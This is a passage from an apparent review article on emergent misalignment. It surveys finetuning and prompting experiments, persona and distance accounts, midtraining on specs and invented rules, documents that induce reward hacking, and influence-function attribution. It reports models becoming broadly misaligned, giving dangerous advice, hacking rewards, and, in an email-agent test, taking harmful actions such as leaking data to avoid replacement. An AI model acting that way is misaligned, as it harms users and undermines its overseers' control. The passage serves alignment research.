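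Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found a similar accidental association in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers, then asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The right-leaning models preferred right, clockwise and starboard, and the left-leaning models preferred left and anticlockwise. Preferences between east and west did not change. Low taxes and turning right have no connection in economics, but ordinary English uses the word "right" for both.

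### Why a broad persona may be the simpler fit

These experiments show that the models used earlier knowledge. They don't explain why finetuning on birds affects answers about telegraphs, when the model could have learned only to use old names for birds. Betley and colleagues suggest a probabilistic explanation.

Let *D* be the bird data. Let *G* be a model that behaves as if it were the nineteenth century in general, and *N* one that does so only when asked about birds. By Bayes' rule:

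P(*G* | *D*) / P(*N* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *G*) / P(*D* | *N*)] × [P(*G*) / P(*N*)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two models predict the data. It is 1, because all the training prompts ask for a bird, and *G* and *N* behave identically on such prompts. The original, modern assistant predicts the data much worse than either, because it would hardly ever give only archaic names. The outcome therefore depends only on the second ratio, which compares how probable the two models were before finetuning. If training favours simple changes and *G* is simpler than *N*, then *G*, the general persona, is more probable after finetuning.

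Whether the broader behaviour is simpler depends on how easily this particular network can represent it. Betley and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1's pretraining presumably included many texts with nineteenth-century speakers, and none with a speaker who becomes Victorian only when someone mentions birds. The network should therefore already represent the first kind of speaker, but would have to learn to represent the second. Betley and colleagues also finetuned with LoRA and few examples, which leaves little scope for learning a new representation.

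The evidence for this account is indirect. Betley and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who studied models finetuned on bad medical advice and found that models that confined the bad advice to medicine needed larger weight changes than broadly misaligned models to fit the training data equally well. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the bird names. Betley and colleagues present their explanation as an attempt to make sense of the results afterwards, and they doubt that it can easily become a theory that predicts how a model will generalise from new data.

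They tested one prediction of the formula in a different setting. If the training data include prompts that the broad persona would answer wrongly, that persona predicts the data less well, so finetuning should favour the narrow one. They marked the Hitler examples with distinctive formatting and mixed them with ordinary helpful answers, which made up 97% of the data. The finetuned model then took on the persona only when a prompt had the formatting. Graham and colleagues found a weaker effect when they mixed equal amounts of economics answers and general assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten areas they tested, while the right-leaning model differed in only two.

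### The same examples in the prompt

When the examples are given in the prompt, the weights don't change, so any fact in the answer that the prompt doesn't supply must come from earlier training. The argument by exclusion is harder to make for finetuning, because a fact might have entered the weights indirectly. Training only a new word's embedding mostly avoids this problem, because the other weights stay fixed.

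In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put the biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. With about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name, parents and birth. With about ten, it nearly always did. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. None of the facts concern ethics or politics, so the model's knowledge of Hitler's views must already have been in its weights.

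They describe prompting and finetuning as two ways of adding to the same total:

log-odds of the persona = prior log-odds + Δ<sub>finetuning</sub> + Δ<sub>prompt</sub>

If this is right, evidence in the prompt should be able to cancel the effect of light finetuning but not of heavy finetuning. Berczi and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled the prompt with answers typical of an AI assistant. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the finetuning data, but only 14% after five.

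Prompting did not reproduce every case. With up to 90 examples, the bird names produced essentially no change of persona. Two other datasets that had worked in finetuning, one of old German names for cities now in Poland or Czechia and one of only Israeli dishes, also produced essentially no change. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting works only when pretraining has given the model a coherent and well-known character to adopt, which a list of birds does not describe. But before it was finetuned on birds, GPT-4.1 must already have learned that the US once had 38 states. Prompting may fail because the examples are too weak to bring out the knowledge, so a failure doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

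Graham and colleagues put five of the economics questions and answers into GPT-4.1's prompt and compared how far its opinions shifted with the shift after finetuning. On new economics questions, the prompt reproduced most of the shift. On other subjects, such as criminal justice or the environment, it generally moved the model's opinions in the same direction as finetuning, but much less. The right-leaning examples had little effect on most subjects.

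The gap was widest for extreme answers. When asked open questions, such as its opinion of a particular ethnic group, the right-leaning finetuned model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. With a prompt built from the insecure-code examples, GPT-4.1 did not become broadly misaligned. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting can't override safety training.

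The direction of these shifts therefore reflects associations that GPT-4.1 had before finetuning. What finetuning adds is less clear, but it might strengthen those associations or weaken the safety training that normally suppresses them. Finetuning also used more data, with four passes over 200 examples compared with five examples in the prompt. The extra data can't fully explain the difference, because five examples were enough to produce most of the shift on economics itself.

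### The same finetuning at different points in pretraining

A better test of pretraining's role is to keep the finetuning data fixed and vary the amount of pretraining before it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using Olmo 3 checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers released from many points in its training. They finetuned a series of these checkpoints on the function and city tasks from *Connecting the Dots*, and on the insecure code.

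Success on both tasks appeared, disappeared and returned as pretraining continued, rather than lasting once a checkpoint knew enough about Paris. Finetuning on insecure code had an equally unstable effect, making some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely.

All the checkpoints came from general pretraining, before midtraining began. If a checkpoint could be finetuned to name the city behind a label, its knowledge of that city therefore came from pretraining. For Olmo 3 and these questions, midtraining and post-training were not necessary. The instability across checkpoints also shows that knowing about a city is not enough for a model to name it after finetuning, since a model is unlikely to forget Paris and relearn it a few billion tokens later.

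Wen and colleagues give more detailed figures for tests that used only prompts. In one, the prompt contained simple sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model got the last sum right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In another, the prompt contained about 90 facts about Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model named him correctly about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

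They considered three less interesting explanations for the swings:

- The model's scores might fluctuate on every test. On ten common datasets, however, they were stable throughout pretraining.
- Scoring answers as simply right or wrong might turn small changes into large ones. The swings remained when the researchers measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers.
- The weights might be jumping about from one training step to the next. But one more step of pretraining hardly changed the results, even at a high learning rate, and merging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

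Wen and colleagues ran these checks on the prompting tests, so they don't rule out other explanations for the finetuning results. For example, Feng and colleagues found that generalisation from finetuned facts often appeared only at certain learning rates. Finetuning settings that work for one checkpoint may not work for the next, so finetuning could fail to make use of the knowledge and its representation even if both are intact.

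Their explanation is that the representations that finetuning relies on may suddenly break and recover during pretraining. They think that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for limited room in the network, and that the most recent data determine which prevail. This is a conjecture, and they did not check whether the representations of cities or functions had broken. They do have some evidence that the data matter, because when they continued pretraining on documents chosen to encourage either solving the sums or copying the sequence, the model's behaviour settled in the intended direction. They describe this experiment as small and preliminary, and it covered only that one test.

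*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world to control the whole pretraining corpus, and varied how much of it showed a misaligned way of doing each task. Models were then finetuned on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. The amount of misaligned pretraining data made little difference to how far the behaviour spread when the task was easy, but when the task was hard, more such data increased the spread from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the behaviour's strength on the trained task. The representations that support broad generalisation may therefore depend on earlier exposure only when the behaviour is difficult to learn.

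In larger models, emergent misalignment could plausibly come from the many stories and articles in which AI systems turn against people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data differed in its text about AI. One model's data had this text filtered out, and another's had added examples of well-behaved AI. All four models became misaligned after narrow finetuning, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. If pretraining is the source of the misaligned behaviour, models must be able to learn it from texts about other things, such as human villains or bad advice.

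### Personas or distance from the training data

Researchers also disagree about what the model learned before finetuning. On one view, it learned a set of characters, and narrow finetuning makes it act as a bad one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million directions. The hope is that each direction will correspond to something recognisable in the text.

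The OpenAI researchers measured how active each direction was before and after finetuning on incorrect advice, and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They used each one as a steering vector and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Because adding the direction changed the original model's behaviour, it must have had some meaning in that model before finetuning.

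The researchers also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries much less information than a written example, so it is hard to see how scores alone could teach the model a new character. The researchers suggest that the training used a representation the model already had. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. That choice was based on their hypothesis, so it isn't evidence for it.

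To test the idea, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the same speaker as careful. From the differences in activations, he identified a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout finetuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

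This is strong evidence that the structure existed before the harmful finetuning, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The removal may have blocked learning in general, not just the spread of that behaviour to other subjects. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already been post-trained, and he leaves open which stage of training created them.

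Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They argue that misalignment spreads in the same way as other things that models learn, mostly to prompts that resemble the training data. For each test prompt *x*, they took its activation *h*(*x*) in a middle layer of the model before finetuning and measured its distance from μ, the average activation for the training prompts:

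*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), μ)

They then finetuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score how harmful its answer to each prompt was. The test used 822 prompts from real chatbot users and 12 combinations of six models and four sets of harmful data. The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before finetuning.

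The correlation of −0.73 is for groups of up to 20 prompts, not single prompts, and comes from the layer that gave the best result for each model. Both choices make the correlation look stronger, although Li and colleagues found the same pattern across many layers. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. Such prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, which could explain part of the result.

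Other findings are harder to reconcile with a single persona. When Li and colleagues wrote the same training content as conversational advice and as code, training on the code version led to 52.5% less misalignment on average on the usual questions. The directions that represented misalignment in models trained on medical and financial advice were similar to each other, but nearly perpendicular or only weakly similar to the direction in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that misalignment depended on superficial properties of the data. Models seemed to recover after very few good examples, but this was largely because those examples differed in length from the bad ones.

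Li and colleagues argue against personas mainly by comparing the finetuned models with models prompted to be evil. The prompted models also gave harmful answers, but on average the harm did not decrease with distance from the finetuning data. This rules out the idea that finetuning simply switches the model to an evil character for every prompt. However, finetuning could still produce a character that becomes stronger the more closely a prompt resembles the training data, which would explain the correlation found in the finetuned models.

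Some recent results fit this combined view. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>other</sub>) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>trained</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>trained</sub> and *p*<sub>other</sub> are the rates of the behaviour in the trained subject and the other one, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For each pair of subjects, models from different developers fell on roughly the same line, with some exceptions, as one would expect if they had learned similar characters from similar text. The line differed between pairs, as the distance account predicts. Unsafe behaviour spread less when the researchers trained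 only the last three layers than when they trained the first three. This resembles the John Doe result, in which facts stored late in the network were of little use in a further step.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from those of its default persona. The further a prompt moved them, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In this account, a behaviour spreads widely when the model learns it as part of its default persona.

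The persona and distance accounts both rely on structure the model had before the harmful finetuning. Li and colleagues calculate their distances from the original model's activations, so even if they are right about personas, earlier training determined which prompts count as similar. The distance predicts only how harmful an answer will be. It doesn't explain where the answer's content comes from, such as how to run a Ponzi scheme, and the finetuning data don't contain that content either.

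Most of these measurements come from models that had already been through post-training, so they can't show that the structure came from pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this. They used activations recorded before the harmful finetuning to predict how misaligned a finetuned model's answers to particular questions would be, and this worked with the pretrained model as well as with the version trained to follow instructions. But the activations may just reflect the subject of a question, since questions on some subjects lead to harmful answers more often than others. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) link features of this kind to web documents about villains and domination.

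## Midtraining text that changes what finetuning teaches

Researchers can't change the pretraining of a released model, so they usually have to infer how earlier text affected a finetuned model. Midtraining allows a more direct test, because they can write the documents themselves. They train two copies of a pretrained model on different documents and then finetune both on the same examples. If the copies' behaviour differs by more than chance variation between runs, the documents must be the cause.

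For Q17, an experimenter could invent a festival called the Night of Blue Lamps. They would midtrain one copy of the model on documents that place the festival in Lisbon, and another on documents that place it in Madrid, then finetune both on the same distances from Q17 to other cities. If only the first copy outputs that Q17 hosts the festival, it learned this from its midtraining documents, since the pretraining data contains no such festival. The comparison explains only the difference between the copies, as both would still depend on pretraining for Lisbon's location.

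### Two sets of values from the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with values instead of a city. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec's reason was that affordable things are better, and the other's was a preference for things associated with American culture.

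They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on synthetic documents about the first spec and another copy on synthetic documents about the second. They then finetuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed the cheese preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations could not have caused this difference, because they were identical.

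*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually make such documents. They divide a spec into separate facts or values and have a model write many documents that each support a few of them. The documents vary in type and setting but agree in content. In model spec midtraining, the documents also connect specific behaviours with the values behind them.

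Llama had to apply these descriptions to itself. The documents were about how a model should behave, and the copies were trained on them before any training to answer as an assistant. The copies also had to extend a value from cheese to other subjects, but they did not have to infer it from cheese alone, because the specs stated it.

To check whether the documents could produce the values without the cheese conversations, Li and colleagues trained some models on only the documents and general instruction-following data. These models showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

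Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and got less consistent results. For each model and each value, they calculated whether the documents had a larger effect with the cheese finetuning than without it. The extra effect was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. It appeared only for American values in Llama and only for affordability in Mistral-Nemo.

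In three of the models, the pro-American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them, so filtering out those conversations would not have removed the views. The documents are the source of the views in these models too, but they did not change what the finetuning taught. Baines and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not have all the original data, so some of the variation between models may be chance.

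Li and colleagues also tested models as email agents for a company. The agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking confidential data. Without further training, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, took harmful actions 68% of the time. Finetuning on short conversations with written reasoning reduced this to 48%, and adding midtraining on a spec about self-preservation reduced it to 5%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the spec's content from the effect of training on more documents about AI.

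Comparing three specs with the same five rules gives better evidence that the content matters. When the spec contained only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate was 12% when the spec had more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the reasons for the rules. Li and colleagues matched the amount of training text across the specs, which is a weaker control than the identical cheese conversations.

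### Rules from an invented world

Llama had already learned about affordability and American culture in pretraining, so the documents may only have made one familiar value more prominent. Baines and colleagues reduced this problem by inventing a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. Under the "Charter", a crew must have enough skill, any required specialty and fewer than three runs that week. Among qualifying crews, the one with the fewest runs that year gets the job, with further rules for ties. The Charter never mentions cost. Under the alternative rule, "Coin", the cheapest crew gets the job.

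The researchers tried to make the two sets of documents differ only in the rule. A planning model chose each document's title, audience and summary without being shown either rule. One of several models then wrote the document twice, once for each rule, and revised both versions. The planning model was then given the rule and rejected documents that misstated it or added new reasons for choosing a crew. Automatic checks removed near-duplicates and any document containing crew names reserved for the test.

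The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter open model, on 190 million tokens, counting repeated passes through the documents. After some general instruction training, they finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules chose the same crew. When the rules disagreed, the copy trained on Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both copies were finetuned on the same examples, so the different choices must come from the documents.

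The copies had to turn descriptions of clerks into their own decisions as clerks, but many of the documents also contained worked examples that a copy could have learned to imitate. To test this, Baines and colleagues finetuned models on examples that required only five of the Charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time after midtraining on the Charter, compared with 19% for a control model midtrained on ordinary text. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions, so part of what looked like learning from descriptions had come from examples.

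A small amount of conflicting finetuning data had a large effect. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite rule. The Charter copy then followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin copy's preference for the cheapest crew fell to 46%. But the Charter copy could still explain the Charter and still said it preferred following rules to making a profit. Its statements about the Charter came from midtraining, while its choices now depended mainly on a few finetuning examples, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out what causes its behaviour.

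In a second experiment, the documents described an invented programming language, "Python 4". After training on them, but before finetuning on programming tasks, GLM-4.5-Air used four selected rules of the language in 75% of the test cases that called for them. It had clearly learned these rules from this training, because a model that had not trained on the documents used them in less than 1% of cases. Finetuning on 1,024 examples, mostly solutions that used four other rules of the language, reduced GLM-4.5-Air's use of the selected rules from 75% to 50%.

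### A new name defined before finetuning

Midtraining can also give a new name a meaning before finetuning uses it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model. They wrote documents in which AI systems behave unsafely in a "quarantine" mode marked by the token, and normally otherwise. After general chat training, they finetuned the model on dangerous advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. They used the token in a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell the model it was in quarantine mode.

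When tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time. A model finetuned with the same instructions and advice, but without the midtraining documents, did so 49% of the time. Across six broader tests, the rates of misaligned behaviour were 17% and 41% respectively. The documents therefore limited how far the behaviour spread from the finetuning data. The comparison isn't quite exact, because the second model read the name as several ordinary tokens instead of a single new token.

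O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the documents had to be about unsafe behaviour. In three controls, the documents described a mode that made an AI relate every question to baking, talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, or behave no differently. On average, the control documents reduced dangerous advice by about 9 percentage points and misalignment on the broader tests by about 13. Documents about unsafe behaviour reduced them by about 32 and 20 points respectively. The specific meaning of the name therefore mattered more for dangerous advice than for broader misalignment, where the controls produced much of the same reduction.

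The model had to apply descriptions of other AI systems to itself when its prompt contained the token, but it also applied what it had learned to names it should have treated as different. Dangerous advice rose from 21% to 51% with the instruction "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which used the ordinary word instead of the token. Replacing "quarantine" with "sandbox" or "simulation" gave 38% and 43%. None of these prompts produced dangerous advice before the finetuning. The wording "in ... mode" may explain part of the rise, since the finetuning instructions had used similar phrases.

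These results are for one configuration of one model. The method did not work on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. A 550-billion-parameter model improved on the broader tests, but its advice did not noticeably improve. With the 120-billion-parameter model, adding more documents helped only up to a point. The rate of dangerous advice was 26% after midtraining on 300 million tokens of these documents and 38% after 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many descriptions of misaligned AI may eventually outweigh the condition attached to them.

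### Documents about Claude

The documents in these experiments often included examples of the behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues instead tried to teach a behaviour by description alone in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The Anthropic researchers wrote one set of documents about a world in which Claude, the company's model, always hacks rewards when it can, and another about a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length and used the relevant words about equally often, but neither demonstrated it.

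The tests included requests that gave a model an opportunity to cheat, such as writing an enthusiastic phone review from a list of specifications. The largest model in one series hacked in 4.7% of responses before training on the documents. The rate was 9.1% after training on the documents about a hacking Claude and 3.5% after training on the other set. The corresponding rates for a separate Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, one model in the series did not hack more after training on the documents about a hacking Claude, and another did not hack less after training on the other set.

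Both sets discussed reward hacking, so exposure to the subject alone can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. The first set was larger and contained extra claims. The difference in size probably mattered little, because Hu and colleagues found that most of the change happened within the first 59 million tokens.

To follow the descriptions of Claude, a model would have to apply them to itself. But some of the extra claims were about any language model or any agent that seeks reward, and a model could have followed those without identifying itself as Claude. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that a model can act on a description than that it can transfer what it learned from one name to another. The model must have already learned how to exaggerate a phone's features in pretraining, and the documents made it more likely to do so.

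Realistic post-training removed much of the effect. The models no longer cheated on programming tasks by overwriting the tests, and most other differences became small or disappeared. A further experiment suggests that the documents could still influence what models learned next. Hu and colleagues first trained the models to be helpful, after which they all rarely reasoned about how to maximise reward. Reinforcement learning that rewarded both hacks and honest solutions then made all the models hack more, but those trained on documents describing a Claude that hacks reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

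### Documents about AI systems in general

*Alignment Pretraining* used documents about many kinds of AI systems. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For two of the models, about 1% of this data was synthetic. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing safe actions in difficult situations, and the other's showed them choosing harmful actions. The documents were written as research papers, news reports, science fiction and similar texts.

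Each test question told the model that it was an AI assistant and offered it one safe and one harmful action. The model trained without synthetic documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Random choices would give 50%, so the model trained without synthetic documents had only a slight preference for safe actions. The documents about badly behaved AI removed that preference but did not make the model clearly prefer harmful actions.

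Memorisation could explain some of these results, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like those in the questions. They therefore also tested with questions from AI safety textbooks, for which they had written no documents. The good examples still reduced harmful choices, from 40% to 6%. With the bad examples, the rate stayed at 40%, so their small effect on the first set may have depended on the documents closely resembling the questions.

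The models' answers to the textbook questions show that they could apply stories about other AI systems to the role of "an AI assistant" in new situations. The evidence about what caused this effect is strongest for the models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, since they started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unmodified model. About 500 million tokens of these documents were enough for a large change, so the effect did not require differences in pretraining.

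The models still differed after identical post-training. When the prompt told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. The documents influenced how the models answered questions about an AI assistant, but did not prevent emergent misalignment after harmful finetuning.

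### Larger models and less similar tests

The effect may not carry over to more capable models or to tests that look less like the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used about 340 million tokens of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents on a model similar in size to its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on the good examples, another on the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

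The three copies scored in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but the differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable.

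The conversation tests show why comparing against a copy with no extra documents is not enough. Both copies trained on extra documents behaved as well as that copy or better, including the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. If OpenAI had tested only the documents about well-behaved AI, the good behaviour in them would have seemed to cause any improvement. Since the documents about bad behaviour had a similar effect, the researchers suggest that both sets made alignment more prominent to the model. The documents may still have caused the change, but probably not through the specific behaviour they describe.

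The effect's disappearance on agent tasks is harder to interpret. These copies also had to apply what they had learned about fictional AI systems to their own conduct, and they may have failed to do this in unfamiliar settings. Alternatively, the reasoning training may have replaced what they learned from the documents. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Baines and colleagues found some evidence that the method of later training matters. They added the weight changes from Charter midtraining to a Gemma 4 model and finetuned it on ambiguous assignments. After training on example answers, the model followed the Charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter and then chose the cheapest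 crew anyway.

Pressure in the prompt can have a similar result. In constitutional midtraining, the documents discuss a developer's written principles, and the model has to apply them to its own conduct. Baines and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues, who found benefits in several settings. After finetuning, the benefits were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure or deal with a conflict. A model's ordinary answers can therefore come from midtraining even if the model abandons them when a user pushes back. To find out whether the documents still have any influence under pressure, an experimenter would have to apply the same pressure to a copy of the model trained without them.

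## How training-data attribution works

Researchers can find out what certain documents contributed to a model by training a copy without them, but they must already know which documents to suspect. If any of several million texts could be responsible for an answer, testing them one at a time would take several million training runs. Training-data attribution methods estimate the results of those runs, usually from a single training run.

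### The leave-one-out effect

Most of these methods try to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model's output if it were retrained without one example. Let *z* be a training example and *q* a query, such as "Which river does Q17 stand on?" with the answer "the Tagus". The loss *L*(*q*, θ) is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the answer, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. The leave-one-out effect is:

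LOO(*z*, *q*) = *L*(*q*, θ<sub>−*z*</sub>) − *L*(*q*, θ\*)

Training on all the data produces the weights θ\*, and training without *z* produces θ<sub>−*z*</sub>. A positive value means the answer would be less probable without *z*, so *z* helped produce it.

Papers differ in the sign they give influence scores. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) measures the effect of giving *z* more weight, so its scores are negative for helpful examples. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the leave-one-out sign and traces the opposite convention to Koh and Liang, whose 2017 paper brought influence functions from statistics into deep learning.

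Directly measuring the effect of every example in the city task of *Connecting the Dots* would take 25,225 extra finetuning runs. Measuring the effect of a single pretraining document would take a second pretraining run.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Researchers calculate how the trained weights would respond to a tiny reduction in the importance of *z*, then extend that response in a straight line to full removal. The derivation below follows Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

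Training on *N* examples minimises their average loss, *J*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, θ). Reducing the weight of *z* by ε changes the best weights to:

θ(ε) = argmin<sub>θ</sub> [*J*(θ) − ε*L*(*z*, θ)]

At ε = 0 these are the original weights θ\*. At ε = 1/*N*, the subtracted term cancels the contribution of *z* to the average, so *z* is gone. The gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to each weight) is zero at a minimum:

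∇*J*(θ(ε)) − ε∇*L*(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives:

*H* · dθ/dε = ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*), and so dθ/dε = *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*, θ\*)

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J* at θ\*, which describes how the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by 1/*N* gives the estimated change in the weights, and the chain rule turns that into a change in the query's loss:

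*I*(*z*, *q*) = (1/*N*) ∇*L*(*q*, θ\*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*)

Reading the formula from right to left, the first term is the example gradient ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*), the direction in which removing *z* from the training data would push the weights. The inverse Hessian determines how far they would move. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, the other examples keep the weights almost in place, but in flat directions the same push moves them a long way. The query gradient ∇*L*(*q*, θ\*) converts this movement into a change in the query's loss. The superscript T means that the query gradient and the movement are multiplied entry by entry and the products added, which gives a single number.

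### A worked case with three numbers

Suppose a model has one weight θ and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on a number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ\* = 3. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so *H* = 1. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula estimates that removing 6 would change θ by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. Retraining on only 1 and 2 would actually give their mean, 1.5.

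If the query is also the number 6, its gradient is also −3, so the estimated rise in its loss is (1/3) × (−3) × 1 × (−3) = 3. The loss actually rises by 5.625, from ½ × 3² = 4.5 to ½ × 4.5² = 10.125.

Most of the shortfall arises because the formula uses the curvature from all three numbers, although removing the 6 also removes a third of it. With the remaining curvature of 2/3, the same push would move θ by −1 ÷ (2/3) = −1.5, which is correct. Underestimating the movement of θ accounts for 2.125 of the missing 2.625. The other 0.5 arises because the formula approximates the query's loss with a straight line. If θ moved to 2, the loss at 6 would rise by 3.5, rather than the estimated 3.

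For a mean of *N* numbers, the estimated movement is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true movement, so the error is tiny with thousands of examples. Neural networks are trained on thousands or billions of examples, but they violate other assumptions of the derivation.

### Networks that are not at a minimum

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. A large network has many equally good sets of weights, and developers usually stop training before it settles at any of them. *H* may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

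Bae and colleagues divided the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes retraining that starts from the finished weights, whereas real retraining starts afresh and may end at different weights.
- To make the matrix invertible, researchers add a damping term, which holds the weights close to their original values.
- If training stopped early, retraining may also reflect the effect of further training, which has nothing to do with *z*.
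- The formula extends a slope in a straight line, as in the worked case.
- Software only approximates the inverse matrix.

The first three accounted for most of the difference in every neural network they tested. They concluded that the estimates were reasonably accurate answers to another question, which they defined through the proximal Bregman response function. This is the set of weights that minimises:

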